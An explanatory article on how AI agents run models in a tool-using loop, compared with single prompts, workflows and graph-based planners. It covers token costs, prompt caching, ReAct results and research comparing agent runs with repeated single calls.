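# Agentic loops and single prompts: how AI agents pursue goals over many steps, and what changes when events start them

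## What happens when a model answers a prompt once

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, after training on a very large body of writing. Most people have used one through a chat window, where a person types a question, the model answers, and nothing further happens until the person types again. Software can also run the same model in a loop, where it requests an action, gets the result back and chooses another action, until it reaches a goal or runs out of time. This kind of system is called an AI agent. Some agents start without a person typing a prompt, such as when a file arrives or at a set time. All of these systems consist of single exchanges with a model, joined by ordinary code.

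### What goes in and what comes out

A call is one request to a language model and the response it returns. In the smallest example in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a manual for developers building on the company's Claude models, the request contains the name of a model, a limit on the length of the answer, and the message "Hello, Claude". The response contains the text "Hello!", a code for why the model stopped, and a count of 12 tokens in the request and 6 in the response.

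Models handle text in units called tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of one, or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives an average of about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token in English, and a count of 1,695 tokens for the US Declaration of Independence. Each token has a number. *How coding agents work*, by the software developer Simon Willison, shows the words "the cat sat on the" turning into six integers. The model continues such a sequence one token at a time, and software turns the new numbers back into text. Providers charge by the token.

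Context is all the text that a model receives in a call. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to "working memory", as opposed to the much larger body of text used in training. Besides the question, it usually includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer writes and the user normally doesn't see), earlier messages, any attached documents, and descriptions of available tools. The context window is the limit on how much the model can handle at once, including its answer. On Anthropic's current models the limit is a million tokens, and one request can include up to 600 images or PDF pages. Filling the window costs more money, and accuracy and recall also get worse as the token count grows, which developers call context rot.

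The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. It appears to remember a chat because the chat software stores the conversation and resends all of it with every new message. In Anthropic's second example, the request contains two earlier messages and a new question, 30 tokens in all, and the answer is 309 tokens long. A follow-up request would have to include all of that, about 340 tokens, before the user's new words. Because the input grows with each exchange, the total number of tokens sent grows roughly with the square of the number of exchanges. If every exchange adds 500 tokens, ten exchanges send about 27,500 tokens, while a system with a memory would need 5,000. Providers partly offset this by charging less for text they have processed recently.

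The model has no memory of earlier exchanges. Anthropic's manual says developers can write the model's earlier replies in a conversation by hand, and the model has no record of its own to check them against.

Providers now offer to store the conversation on their own servers instead of the developer's computer, though it is still stored outside the model. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 2 November 2026 announce a trial feature that does this, so that each later request sends only the new messages. The stored thread expires five minutes after its last use. OpenAI has also stored conversations, but it still bills the earlier tokens as input with every request.

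### A supplier's invoice

A company orders 40 chairs for €4,800, at €120 each with delivery included. Some weeks later, the supplier sends an invoice for €5,130. An accounts clerk attaches the order and the invoice to a single prompt and asks whether they match.

This is easy for a current model, and both documents take up only a small part of its context. A good answer reports that the quantities match and that the invoice's unit price of €126 accounts for €240 of the difference. It identifies the other €90 as a delivery charge the order does not allow for. It can also include a polite email asking the supplier for a corrected invoice.

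The answer can't include anything outside those two documents, such as whether the chairs arrived, whether the company has already paid this invoice, or whether a colleague agreed to the higher price on the phone last Tuesday. If a fraudster has changed the bank details, the new account number will look normal unless the order happens to show the old one. A careful answer may usefully list these as things to check, but somebody else has to check them.

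The answer doesn't change anything either. The draft email is unsent, the invoice is unpaid, and the accounting system has no record that anybody compared the figures. The clerk reads the answer, perhaps checks the €126 against the invoice, looks for the delivery note, and then sends the email, pays, or waits. A digit the model misread leads to a wrong payment only if the clerk doesn't catch it.

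### Tools and the harness

A model only produces text, so it can write an email but can't send it. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own." Developers can offer it tools, which are functions that do things like read a file or send an email. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, picks out the request, runs the function and puts the result into the next call to the model.

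In Willison's example, the system prompt includes instructions for looking up the weather, which the model does by writing a function name and a city between two tags. When a user asks about San Francisco, the model responds with only that request. The harness extracts it, looks up the weather, and calls the model again with the whole exchange so far and the result, 61 degrees and partly cloudy. The model now has the result in its context and can write a sentence for the user.

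The model sees a description of the tool and the result that comes back, but never the code that runs in between. OpenAI's guide for developers includes one sample tool that fetches the weather and another that issues a refund for a lost order. The model's requests for the two look much the same, each with a name and perhaps some arguments. Their effects differ because of the harness, which responds to one with a harmless lookup and to the other by transferring money. Because the harness is ordinary code, its developer can have it run every request immediately, refuse certain ones, or hold each refund until a person approves it.

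The weather answer took two calls to the model, although the user saw one reply. By contrast, ByteByteGo's *The Agent Loop*, an explainer for software engineers, describes a chat assistant that runs Python code as "still one call", because the system returns an output and the interaction ends there. That is a fair description of what the user sees, but it omits the step that matters most for oversight, when a program runs between the model's two responses.

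### The person in between

When a model answers a single prompt, it returns text, which has an effect in the world only when a person acts on it. That person has a chance to catch mistakes before they have consequences, although plenty of people paste a draft into an email without reading to the end.

This protection comes from a person reading the answer before anything is done with it, and making only one call doesn't guarantee that. The accounts department could write a script that sends each invoice and its order to a model, asks for "match" or "differ", and pays the invoice if the answer is "match". The script makes one call per invoice and gives the model no tools, yet the company pays without anyone having read the answer. It is not unusual for programs to use a model's answer directly. Anthropic's manual has a sample that asks for the letter of a multiple-choice answer and stops with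 an error if the reply isn't A, B or C. Such a check catches replies in the wrong form but doesn't detect when the model has chosen the wrong letter.

So this protection applies only when the answer goes to a reader. It is lost once code acts on the answer, even if the model was called only once.

### Long reasoning inside one call

Reasoning models somewhat complicate the idea of answering once, because they produce text that works through the problem before they answer. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes how the model restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons approaches that fail. To find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, for example, it does three divisions and gets 21 before it begins its reply.

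A model can use far more tokens for reasoning than for its reply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range from a few hundred reasoning tokens to tens of thousands, and in its sample response, reasoning took up 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens, or 86%. Even the one-letter quiz answer in Anthropic's manual used 32 tokens. Developers cannot turn reasoning off on several of Anthropic's newest models.

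When a model tries, checks and tries again within one response to a request, this is still a single call rather than an agentic loop, because nothing from outside reaches the model between the first token and the last. Each check compares text with other text that was already in the context or that the model has just written. In the chairs example, a model that reasons at length might catch a slip in multiplying 40 by 126, or notice that the price rise alone leaves €90 unexplained. Such checks can decide whether the answer to a hard problem is right, but further reasoning would not reveal whether the chairs arrived.

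The clerk does see less of how the model reached its answer. Neither company provides the raw reasoning. Anthropic returns a summary written by a different model, and its newer models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for the summary. The clerk therefore mostly has to judge the answer by its content. But the answer still reaches the clerk before any action is taken, as it does with a model that replies at once.

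If a model reasons, requests a tool from the developer's program, and reasons again after receiving the result, the second stretch of reasoning happens in a new call. Anthropic calls the whole sequence one "assistant turn", so a single turn in its documentation can contain several calls.

### Several web searches before one reply

Suppose the clerk now asks a chat product whether €126 is the supplier's current list price. After a short wait, a reply appears with links. This looks like a single call because the clerk asked one question and got one reply, and the chat product may have sent only one request to the company that runs the model. It looks even more like a single call than the weather example, where the developer's own program had to fetch the data.

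The fetching still happens, but out of sight. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the company's servers run the loop. The model writes a search query, the servers run the search and return the results, and the model either searches again or answers. If the model is still searching when the loop reaches its limit, the response comes back marked as paused, and the developer's program has to send it in again for the work to continue. The finished response lists each search with its results. OpenAI's version can also record which pages the model opened and where it searched within a page. OpenAI's guide recommends a reasoning model for questions that need several sources, since such a model can refine its searches as it reads.

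This is several calls inside one wrapper. After the model wrote its first query, new text from outside entered its context, and what it wrote next could depend on that text. If the first search turns up last year's price list, the second can look for this year's. Reasoning alone never brings in outside text, however long it runs. By contrast, if a program looks up the clerk's question before the model has written anything and pastes the results in beside it, there is only one call, even if the program ran five searches, because the model receives one request with a longer context and gives one response.

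Research products are an extreme case. OpenAI's *Deep research* tells developers that a task can take tens of minutes, so describing the result as "one reply" leaves out much of the work that came before it.

The clerk still reads the reply before paying anybody, but nobody checked the searches before the model sent them. Searches mostly just read public pages, and a query about office chairs is little cause for concern. Still, a query sends words outside the company, and a web address can contain data. Since 7 October 2026, the page-fetching tool in Anthropic's hosted agents has opened only addresses that have already appeared in the session, for instance in a user's message or a search result. It refuses an address that appears only in the model's own output. Anthropic says it made the change to reduce the risk of data exfiltration, the leaking of private information to outsiders.

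## The agent loop, step by step

The loop that runs behind a web search is the same one that a coding agent uses to repair a program. It is short. Willison puts a simple version at a few dozen lines of code, and the logic fits in ten:

```
 1  receive the goal
 2  context = instructions + tool descriptions + goal
 3  repeat:
 4      response = call the model with context
 5      add response to context
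 6      if response contains no tool request:
 7          return response and stop
 8      for each tool request in response:
 9          result = run the tool
10          add result to context
```

The goal in line 1 is often a sentence or two that a person types. Line 2 combines it with the system prompt and the tool descriptions to form the context, which is the only thing the loop keeps from then on. Line 3 starts the cycle. Only line 4 involves a model, and it is an ordinary model call. The other lines are the harness. Line 5 saves the model's response to the context, because the next call would otherwise include no record of what the model had requested.

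Lines 6 and 7 end the run and send the text to the user if the response contains no tool request. They don't check whether the work is done, so the run can end with the task unfinished. If the response does contain tool requests, lines 8 to 10 run each tool and add whatever it returns to the context, and the harness calls the model again.

A tool call can return a file, an error message or a refusal. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's coding agent Claude Code, explains that when the harness denies a request, the model receives the rejection as the tool's result. The model then usually tries another approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. Working harnesses also limit steps and spending, and specify which tools need a person's approval.

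### Repairing three failing tests

In an example from the same guide, a developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts contains code, and the tests are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The run takes four steps.

In step 1, the model sees the system prompt, the tool descriptions and that one sentence. It hasn't seen the file, and the sentence doesn't mention which tests fail or why. The model requests the command that runs the tests. The harness runs it, and the output shows three failures.

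In step 2, the model receives all of that again, plus its own request and the output. The output now includes specific failures to explain, so the model generates a request to read two files, the code and the tests.

In step 3, the context also contains both files. The model requests an edit to auth.ts and a second run of the tests. The harness does both, and all three tests pass.

In step 4, the model receives the passing result and writes "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." This response contains no tool request, so the run ends.

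The developer typed one sentence and got one back. In between, the agent called the model four times, ran tools five times, and changed a file on the developer's computer. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Bolin (2026) notes that the main output of such an agent is often the code it changes, and that the closing message signals that the run is over.

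A model answering a single prompt could have written the same edit if the developer had pasted in the two files and the failures, but it could not have used the second test result, which didn't exist until the harness had made the edit. The web search for the supplier's price list only retrieved a page that already existed. Here the model receives the result of its own action, and it could have tried again if one test had still failed.

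Bolin also shows what the harness adds between two calls. In the example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model's first response requests a command that prints the file. Before the second call, Codex adds three items to the context: the model's reasoning, its request, and the command's output. The request and the output share an ID, which ties each result to the request that produced it. The reasoning consists of a readable summary and an encrypted block, which the harness passes along but can't read. Nothing earlier in the context changes, so every prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one.

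The two companies use the word "turn" differently. In Anthropic's guide, a turn is one step, so the test repair took four turns. Bolin uses the word for everything between two messages from the user, which can include hundreds of tool requests.

### Several requests in one response

The model made two requests at once in step 2 and again in step 3. The harness can read both files in step 2 at the same time, since reading changes nothing. In step 3, it has to finish the edit before it starts the tests, or the tests might run on the old code. Anthropic's harness runs tools one at a time if they can change something. It does the same with tools that developers write themselves unless the developer marks them as read-only, and it relies on that label being correct.

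The model writes all the requests in a response before it receives any results, so none of them can depend on another's result. In step 3, it requested the tests before the edit had succeeded or failed. That was harmless because the worst outcome was a wasted test run. It would be worse to request a payment in the same response as the check that the goods had arrived.

Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, found the agent loop in 42 of 70 open-source agent projects, and criticises it for running at most one action at a time. In Wei's example, fixing a bug takes 11 steps in a loop but 6 rounds in a system that plans the dependencies in advance and starts every action that is ready. The loop does make model calls one at a time, but it can run several tools at once. A loop like Anthropic's could already put Wei's two searches in one step and the two file reads in another, so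 the real gap is probably smaller. Wei's paper is a design proposal and has no experiments that measure the gap.

A loop gains more from parallel requests when the model is good at spotting which actions are independent, and developers can train models to do this. In *ParaAgent*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search for several tools at once, work out which tool calls depend on which, and send the independent ones together. On two benchmarks of tool use, the model had the best average success rate of the systems they compared, including some built on the much larger GPT-4.1. Its gains were largest on tasks that needed several tools.

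### ReAct

Wei traces the loop to *ReAct* (short for reasoning and acting), a 2022 paper by Yao, Zhao and colleagues. They credit a robotics project called Inner Monologue with the first closed loop of this kind. At the time, researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. Some prompted models to reason step by step without access to outside information. Others had models choose actions, usually without writing out any reasoning. ReAct combined the two. The model wrote a thought, took an action, received the result, and then wrote another thought.

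Formally, at step *t* an agent has a context *c<sub>t</sub>* and picks an action from a set *A*, such as the moves in a game. ReAct enlarges the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all possible text. A thought is an action from *L*. It is added to the context, so that *c<sub>t+1</sub>* = (*c<sub>t</sub>*, thought), and can influence the next choice, but it doesn't affect the outside world or produce a result.

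Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a Google language model, without training it for the purpose. The prompt contained between one and six worked examples by people, and the model continued in the same pattern. For the two tasks based on Wikipedia it had three actions: search for a page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. They compared ReAct with prompts that had only the reasoning or only the actions. The scores are percentages:

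| Task | Reasoning only | Acting only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages) | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 |
| FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| ALFWorld (household chores in a text game) | – | 45 | 71 |
| WebShop (buying a product that fits a request) | – | 30.1 | 40.0 |

The ALFWorld scores are from the best of six prompts. ReAct averaged 57 across all six, still higher than the 37 scored by BUTLER, a system trained on 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of chore. Human experts scored 59.6 on WebShop.

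The acting-only version in this table also ran in a loop, so the large gains on ALFWorld and WebShop measure the value of writing thoughts between actions rather than the loop itself. The comparison with reasoning alone is closer to a test of the loop, and its results are mixed. The version that combined reasoning and acting scored 4.6 points higher on FEVER but 2 points lower on HotpotQA.

Yao and colleagues read a sample of the HotpotQA answers to find out why. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and for none of ReAct's. But in 23% of ReAct's failures the search returned nothing useful, and another 47% were reasoning errors, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. The best scores on both tasks, 35.1 and 64.6, came from switching from one method to the other when the first got stuck or gave inconsistent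 answers.

Later work cast doubt on the value of the thoughts as well. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the examples in the prompt and concluded that success on tasks like ALFWorld came from how closely the examples resembled the task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions. Even swapping in synonyms could hurt performance. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way of writing prompts, but it matters less for current agents because developers no longer depend on a few examples to get a model to behave this way. In the test repair, for instance, the prompt was a single sentence.

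Training replaced the examples. Yao and colleagues had already tried this on a small scale, training smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful runs. ReAct was the worst of four methods when those models were only prompted, but the best after training. The trained version with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat every prompting method on the one with 540 billion. A survey, *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), lists the methods that followed. ToolLLM in 2023 trained on instructions for using web services. By 2025, projects such as Search-R1 and DeepResearcher were training models over many rounds of searching with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

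Yue and colleagues trained ParaAgent in both stages, first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning in a simulator built on descriptions of 50,011 real tools. Language models supplied many of the tools' responses, since practising on live services would have been costly, unstable and a risk to privacy. The rewards depended on the format of each step, the quality of the plan and the final outcome. Reinforcement learning trains a model directly on whether its own attempts succeed, so it can learn things the demonstrations don't cover.

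### What a run costs

As in a chat, each step of a run sends the whole history again. Suppose the instructions, tool descriptions and goal come to *S* tokens, and each step adds *c* tokens of requests and results. The first call then processes *S* input tokens, the second *S* + *c*, the third *S* + 2*c*, and the *n*th *S* + (*n* − 1)*c*. The total for *n* steps is

*nS* + *c*(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1)) = *nS* + *c* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

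With *S* = 5,000, *c* = 2,000 and *n* = 30, the fixed part comes to 150,000 tokens and the history to 870,000, for a total of 1,020,000. A single call would have used 5,000. The context in the last call is only 63,000 tokens long, so most of the total is the same text sent repeatedly.

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. With these numbers, it exceeds the fixed part from the seventh step on, and a run of 100 steps processes 10.4 million tokens, about ten times as many as the run of 30. Tokens that arrive early add more to the total because the harness resends them in every later call. If the model reads a 10,000-token file in the first step of the 30-step run, the harness sends the file in each of the next 29 calls, for a total of 290,000 tokens. If the model reads it in step 29, the harness sends it only once.

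Tool descriptions also count at every step. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists about 6,600 tokens for the company's set of browser tools, which would add 198,000 tokens over 30 steps even if the model never opened a page. If the model could make all its requests in parallel pairs and finish in 15 steps of 4,000 tokens each, the total would fall to 495,000, a little under half the original.

Prompt caching reduces the price of this repetition. The provider's servers save their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when the next prompt begins the same way. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* stresses that the match must be exact, so one change early in the prompt forces the servers to process everything after it again. The agent loop suits caching well because it only adds to the end of the prompt.

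Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the current prices for a million Claude Fable 5.2 input tokens: $8 normally, $10 when the servers also store them, and $0.20 when the servers read them from storage. Without caching, the 30-step run costs $8.16 in input. With caching, the servers store each of the 63,000 different tokens once, for $0.63, and read the other 957,000 from storage for $0.19. That totals $0.82, about a tenth as much. At the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, caching cuts the input cost of the same run from $10.20 to $1.74.

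Output then becomes a large share of the bill. If the model writes 500 tokens in each step, at $40 per million, output adds $0.60 over 30 steps.

Sources disagree about what caching saves because they count different things. Bolin counts new calculations, and writes that with cache hits the work of running the model grows in proportion to the length of the run instead of its square. *FlowPlan* (2026), on reducing the token use of coding agents, counts all the text in each request, and objects that caching lowers the price but leaves the number of tokens processed unchanged. The bill still includes a term that grows with the square of the run's length, though at a very low price. At the Fable 5.2 prices, reading from the cache starts to cost more than writing to it at around step 100. Caching also frees no room in the context window.

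The savings are easy to lose. Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used it. If a tool late in the run takes six minutes, the next model call has to store the whole context again, which costs about $0.63 instead of $0.03. A one-hour cache is available at $16 per million tokens stored. An early version of Codex lost cache hits because it didn't always list certain tools in the same order.

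Measurements of real runs agree with the general picture. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, four times on each of 500 real software problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a coding question with a single answer. Input accounted for most of the cost, even with caching. The square in the formula describes the growth in input better than the paper's term, "exponential", because the harness carried the full history forward unchanged.

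They also found that *n* and *c* are hard to predict. The most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times the tokens of another. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest runs to the next group and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often went back to view and edit the same files. All the models underestimated their token use when asked to predict it before starting.

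### Cases that look like loops

A script that sends the same prompt to a model 1,000 times, each time with a different file, is making 1,000 single calls. The code loops, but the model's answer about one file never reaches the call about the next. The script could send the files in any order, or all at once, and each call would have the same input. Anthropic sells a batch service for large volumes of requests like these at half the normal price.

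Token use also grows differently. With a 500-token prompt and 2,000-token files, the script processes 2.5 million input tokens. An agent that read the same files one per step, with *S* = 5,000, would process about a billion and fill a million-token context window about halfway through the files. However, the agent could detect at file 400 that it had misinterpreted file 12, which the script could not do.

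A retry after an error is a normal step of the agent loop if the model sees the error. For example, when the test command fails in the middle of a run and the harness adds the error to the context, the model can respond by requesting a different command. But if the connection to the provider fails and the program sends the identical request again, the model has no sign that anything went wrong, and the retry is just a second attempt at the same call.

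A program can fall between repeating a prompt and running an agent loop. Suppose it asks the model for a letter from A to C, gets "D", and calls the model again with a note that the answer was invalid. The note gives the model new information, as an agent loop would, so the second call is more than a repeat. But the model never requested an action, and the program decided what to check and how to respond. It therefore seems better to call this a workflow with a built-in correction.

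Retrying a step also carries a separate risk. Wei points out that ordinary software usually assumes a step can safely run twice, but a repeated model call may give a different answer and a repeated action may have a second effect. If a payment for the 40 chairs goes through but the confirmation gets lost, a retry could pay the supplier twice.

The hardest case is a chat in which a person supplies every result. A clerk asks what to check before paying an invoice, and the model suggests finding the delivery note. The clerk finds it and types that it lists 40 chairs. The model then suggests comparing the bank details with an earlier invoice, and so on. The model's role is almost the same as in an agent run, because it requests something, receives the result and chooses what to request next.

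Whether a question to the user ends the loop depends on how the software handles it, though the user may not notice the difference. In Codex, a question is a response without a tool request, so it ends the loop, and the user's reply starts a new one with the full history attached. Anthropic's harness also has a tool for asking the user questions. If the model uses it, the question is a tool request and the reply is its result, so the loop continues.

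In the chat, though, the clerk rather than a program reads the model's suggestions and carries them out. The clerk can skip a suggestion that makes no sense or go home for the day. An agent loop is by definition kept going by a harness, so the chat is a series of single calls, even though the model contributes as much as it would in an agent. Handing the clerk's part to a harness takes only the last three lines of the pseudocode, and the model need not change.

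## Who chooses the next step: single calls, fixed workflows and agents

A program that calls a model several times can fix the order of the calls in advance or let the model decide it. *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's December 2024 guide for developers, calls the first design a workflow, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths". It calls the second an agent, in which the model directs its own process and chooses which tools to use.

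The guide describes five common workflows. They differ in how far the model's output can change the course of a run:

| Workflow | How it works | What the model's output can change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | Each call works on the output of the one before, for instance to translate marketing copy that an earlier call wrote | The text, and whether a check between calls stops the run |
| Routing | One call sorts the input, such as refund requests and technical questions, and code sends each kind to its own prompt | Which branch runs |
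| Parallelization | Several calls work at the same time, on different parts of a task or on the same task for a vote | The text or the result of the vote |
| Orchestrator-workers | One model splits the task into subtasks, other calls do them, and the first model combines the results | How many subtasks there are, and what they are |
| Evaluator-optimizer | One call writes a draft, another criticises it, and the cycle repeats | How many rounds there are |

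In a company's invoice workflow, one model call might extract the figures, ordinary code might compare them with the order, and another model call might draft an email about any difference. The company could list every possible sequence of actions in advance. With an agent, it could list only the tools and limits, because the model chooses the sequence during the run.

Anthropic recommends the simplest design that works. For many applications that is a single call, with relevant documents and a few examples in the prompt. Workflows suit well-defined tasks that need predictable results. Agents suit problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take, but they cost more and their errors can compound.

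### Rival definitions

In *Building effective agents*, a commentary on Anthropic's guide, Willison complains that most people who talk about agents assume everyone shares their definition. Some use the word for any model with tools, a definition Willison rejects, while others require a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a 2026 report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, counts a system as an agent only if it has a cycle of planning, acting and observing the outcome. The report adds that chess engines and self-driving cars have such loops too.

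These definitions classify a simple code-repair script differently. The script runs the tests, then sends the failures and the faulty file to a model and asks for a corrected file. It saves the correction and runs the tests again, repeating until they pass or it has tried five times. The model has no tools, so the script isn't an agent under a definition that requires them. But each correction responds to the result of the last one, so the script arguably is an agent under Reid and colleagues' definition. Anthropic would call it a workflow, because the script's code runs the tests after every edit and ends the run when they pass.

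Conversely, a chatbot that can look up the weather once before it answers has a tool but can't repeat the cycle, so it counts as an agent only if having a tool is enough to make it one.

Anthropic's distinction seems the most useful for oversight because it depends on whether a person can read the order of the steps before they run. It is limited, though, because the repair script sets the order of the steps but not their content. When it runs the tests, it also runs whatever code the model has just written.

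### Mixed systems

Orchestrator-workers fits awkwardly in Anthropic's list of workflows because the model picks the subtasks. Calling it a workflow still makes sense if the code allows only one round of splitting, working and combining. The label fits less well for one of the guide's examples of evaluator-optimizer, a search in which the evaluator decides whether to search again. Like an agent, that model chooses the next step and when to stop, although the only step it can choose is another search.

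Other systems are workflows with an agent inside them. Suppose the company's program compares each invoice with its order and pays if they match. If they differ, the program starts an agent with access to email and delivery records, and sends the agent's findings to a clerk. The surrounding code controls when the agent starts and where its findings go, but not what it does in between, so a single label for the whole system would hide the part that needs watching. If the agent can send email, for example, it can write to the supplier before the clerk has seen anything.

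A system in which the model writes a plan and code carries it out is harder to classify. For the chairs, the plan might be to find the delivery note, compare the bank details with an earlier invoice, and draft an email. The model chooses every step, but it does so before seeing any results. This seems closest to a single call whose answer is a program. Somebody can read the plan before it runs, as the clerk reads a draft, and code can reject a plan that includes a payment. But if the plan fails and the model receives the error and writes a new one, the system is running an agent loop in which each action is a whole plan.

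Separating planning from execution can make agents more accurate and reduce their token use. Wei cites a system called Routine, which used structured planning scripts to raise the accuracy of multi-step tool use in business settings from 41% to 96%. Another, Task-Decoupled Planning, cut token use by up to 82% by giving each subtask its own limited context.

### A fixed graph instead of a free loop

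Wei's own proposal, Graph Harness (April 2026), goes further. A planner first lays out the task as a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps joined by arrows that never lead back to an earlier step. An arrow from "read the file" to "find the cause" means that the agent must read the file before it looks for the cause. Ordinary code starts each step once the steps it depends on have finished.

The graph can't change while it runs, so any change of structure requires a new, numbered version of the plan. When a step fails, a separate recovery layer first retries it, then repairs part of the plan, and only then requests a new plan. It can't skip a level, and each level has a limited budget. Steps don't see the history of earlier failures, which might distort later reasoning.

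This makes a run easier to check and to reconstruct. Code can look for circular dependencies and unreachable steps before the run starts, and afterwards every action belongs to a known version of the plan. In a free loop, the model can change its approach mid-run without leaving a clear record. Wei also objects that a free loop can retry forever, but a stopping bound already prevents that, though more crudely.

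The drawback is that the system can't add a step in response to something it has just found. Wei accepts that this rules out open-ended research and requests such as "Investigate the outage and fix whatever is broken", where each finding determines where to look next. Investigating the unexplained €90 could easily be such a task. In LangGraph, by contrast, which Wei describes as the most widely adopted graph framework, the graph can change during a run and the model's output can decide which branch to follow.

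The system also depends heavily on the planner. An unnecessary arrow only slows the run, but a missing one lets a step start without information it needs, and one bad plan can spoil several parallel steps. If the planner requires two alternative repairs to succeed when one would do, the system keeps retrying the repair that can't work and eventually has to replan. Wei estimates that a minimal version would take 3,300 to 6,500 lines of code, compared with 300 to 500 for a simple agent loop.

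Wei reports no experiments, so the evidence that the benefits are worth this is informal. In the survey of 70 projects, Wei saw agents stuck in cycles of failure in three of the four graph-based systems, but in none of the seven that had an explicit list of states and allowed moves between them. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a graph doesn't help much unless it also restricts what can happen next. The proposal is also somewhat inconsistent about its restrictions. It rules out running rival attempts side by side and keeping whichever works, yet its main example starts two alternative patches at once and continues with the one that succeeds.

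### Computation, attempts and feedback

Agents often get better results than single calls, but the loop may not be the reason. An agent usually uses more computation, may make several attempts, and gets feedback from outside, such as the result of a test. Only the feedback needs a loop, since a reasoning model can do more computation within one call, and a script can send the same prompt ten times.

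Early comparisons mixed these causes together. Many used SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects, which counts a repair as successful if it passes the benchmark's tests. *SWE-RM* (2025) contrasts two kinds of system from 2024. SWE-agent and OpenHands let a model work over many steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. Agentless used a fixed pipeline that located the fault and then wrote a repair.

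Agentless got competitive scores, which suggested that choosing steps freely helped less than it had seemed to. But *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that Agentless removed both the loop and the running of code, so its results can't show what each contributes separately.

A comparison can also be unfair to the single call. In *AgentForge* (2026), one baseline is a single call to GPT-4o with a description of the problem. Another is a ReAct agent that uses the same model for up to ten steps and can read files, write code and run tests. Any gap between the two could come from the feedback, the extra calls or simply the agent's access to the code.

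#### More attempts

The value of extra attempts is easy to calculate in a simple case. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Suppose an attempt costs *c* and the budget is *C*, which pays for *k* = *C*/*c* attempts. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*C*/*c*</sup>. For a given budget, that probability is lowest for the method with the highest value of

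−ln(1 − *p*) / *c*

Suppose a single call costs $0.05 and succeeds 30% of the time, while an agent run costs $0.20 and succeeds 60% of the time. The agent succeeds twice as often per run, but the formula gives 7.1 per dollar for the call and 4.6 for the agent. For the same $0.20, at least one of four separate calls succeeds 76% of the time.

In *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, Dong and Shigida (2026) derived this rule and tested it on 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. With up to $2 per problem, they compared repeated single calls, one run of SWE-agent, and three SWE-agent runs with a third of the money each. Repeated calls solved more problems at every budget, for all the models and difficulty levels they tried. Repeated calls also did better when the comparison counted calls instead of dollars, so the cost of the agent's growing context wasn't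 the only reason. Some failed agents kept trying variations on the same wrong idea, where a fresh call might have started with a better one.

So on these problems, spending the money on repeated calls worked better than spending it on the loop. However, this result depends heavily on the contest judge, which gave the repeated calls a kind of outside feedback: they could keep producing answers until it accepted one. Without a judge, someone has to pick the right answer from all the attempts. Repeated attempts also have to be harmless, which rules out tasks such as paying a supplier. Dong and Shigida tested only one agent framework, and they exclude interactive work such as software engineering from their conclusion.

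*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) accounts for both kinds of effort with a measure called Pass@(K,T), in which K is the number of attempts and T is the length of interaction allowed in each. A high K with a low T is close to repeated single calls, and a K of 1 with a high T is one long run. The paper also proposes a training method that varies T and tells the model how much of it is left. A run that exceeds the limit gets no reward, so the model can't always rely on another try.

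#### Feedback

Feedback and extra attempts can each greatly increase the share of problems an agent solves. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) tested a ReAct agent on bugs that had caused tests to fail. When the agent could see test results, the share of bugs it solved in a single run rose from 28.5% to 43.9%. Five runs per bug raised the share to 61.0%. If every bug had the same 43.9% chance of being solved in each run, the formula above would predict 94%. The actual figure is much lower because bugs differ in difficulty, and an agent that fails to fix a bug in one run will often fail in the other four.

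Lin and colleagues found almost no benefit from letting agents run code. They gave three agents 200 SWE-bench problems under five sets of rules, for 3,000 attempts in all. Under the strictest rules, the prompt told the agent not to run tests, and the environment lacked the libraries that the tests needed. The agent could still search and read files in a loop. For the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, the success rate was 1.25 percentage points lower than with no restrictions, a net difference of five repairs in 400 that isn't statistically significant. Claude Code also used 56% to 62% fewer tokens when it couldn't run code.

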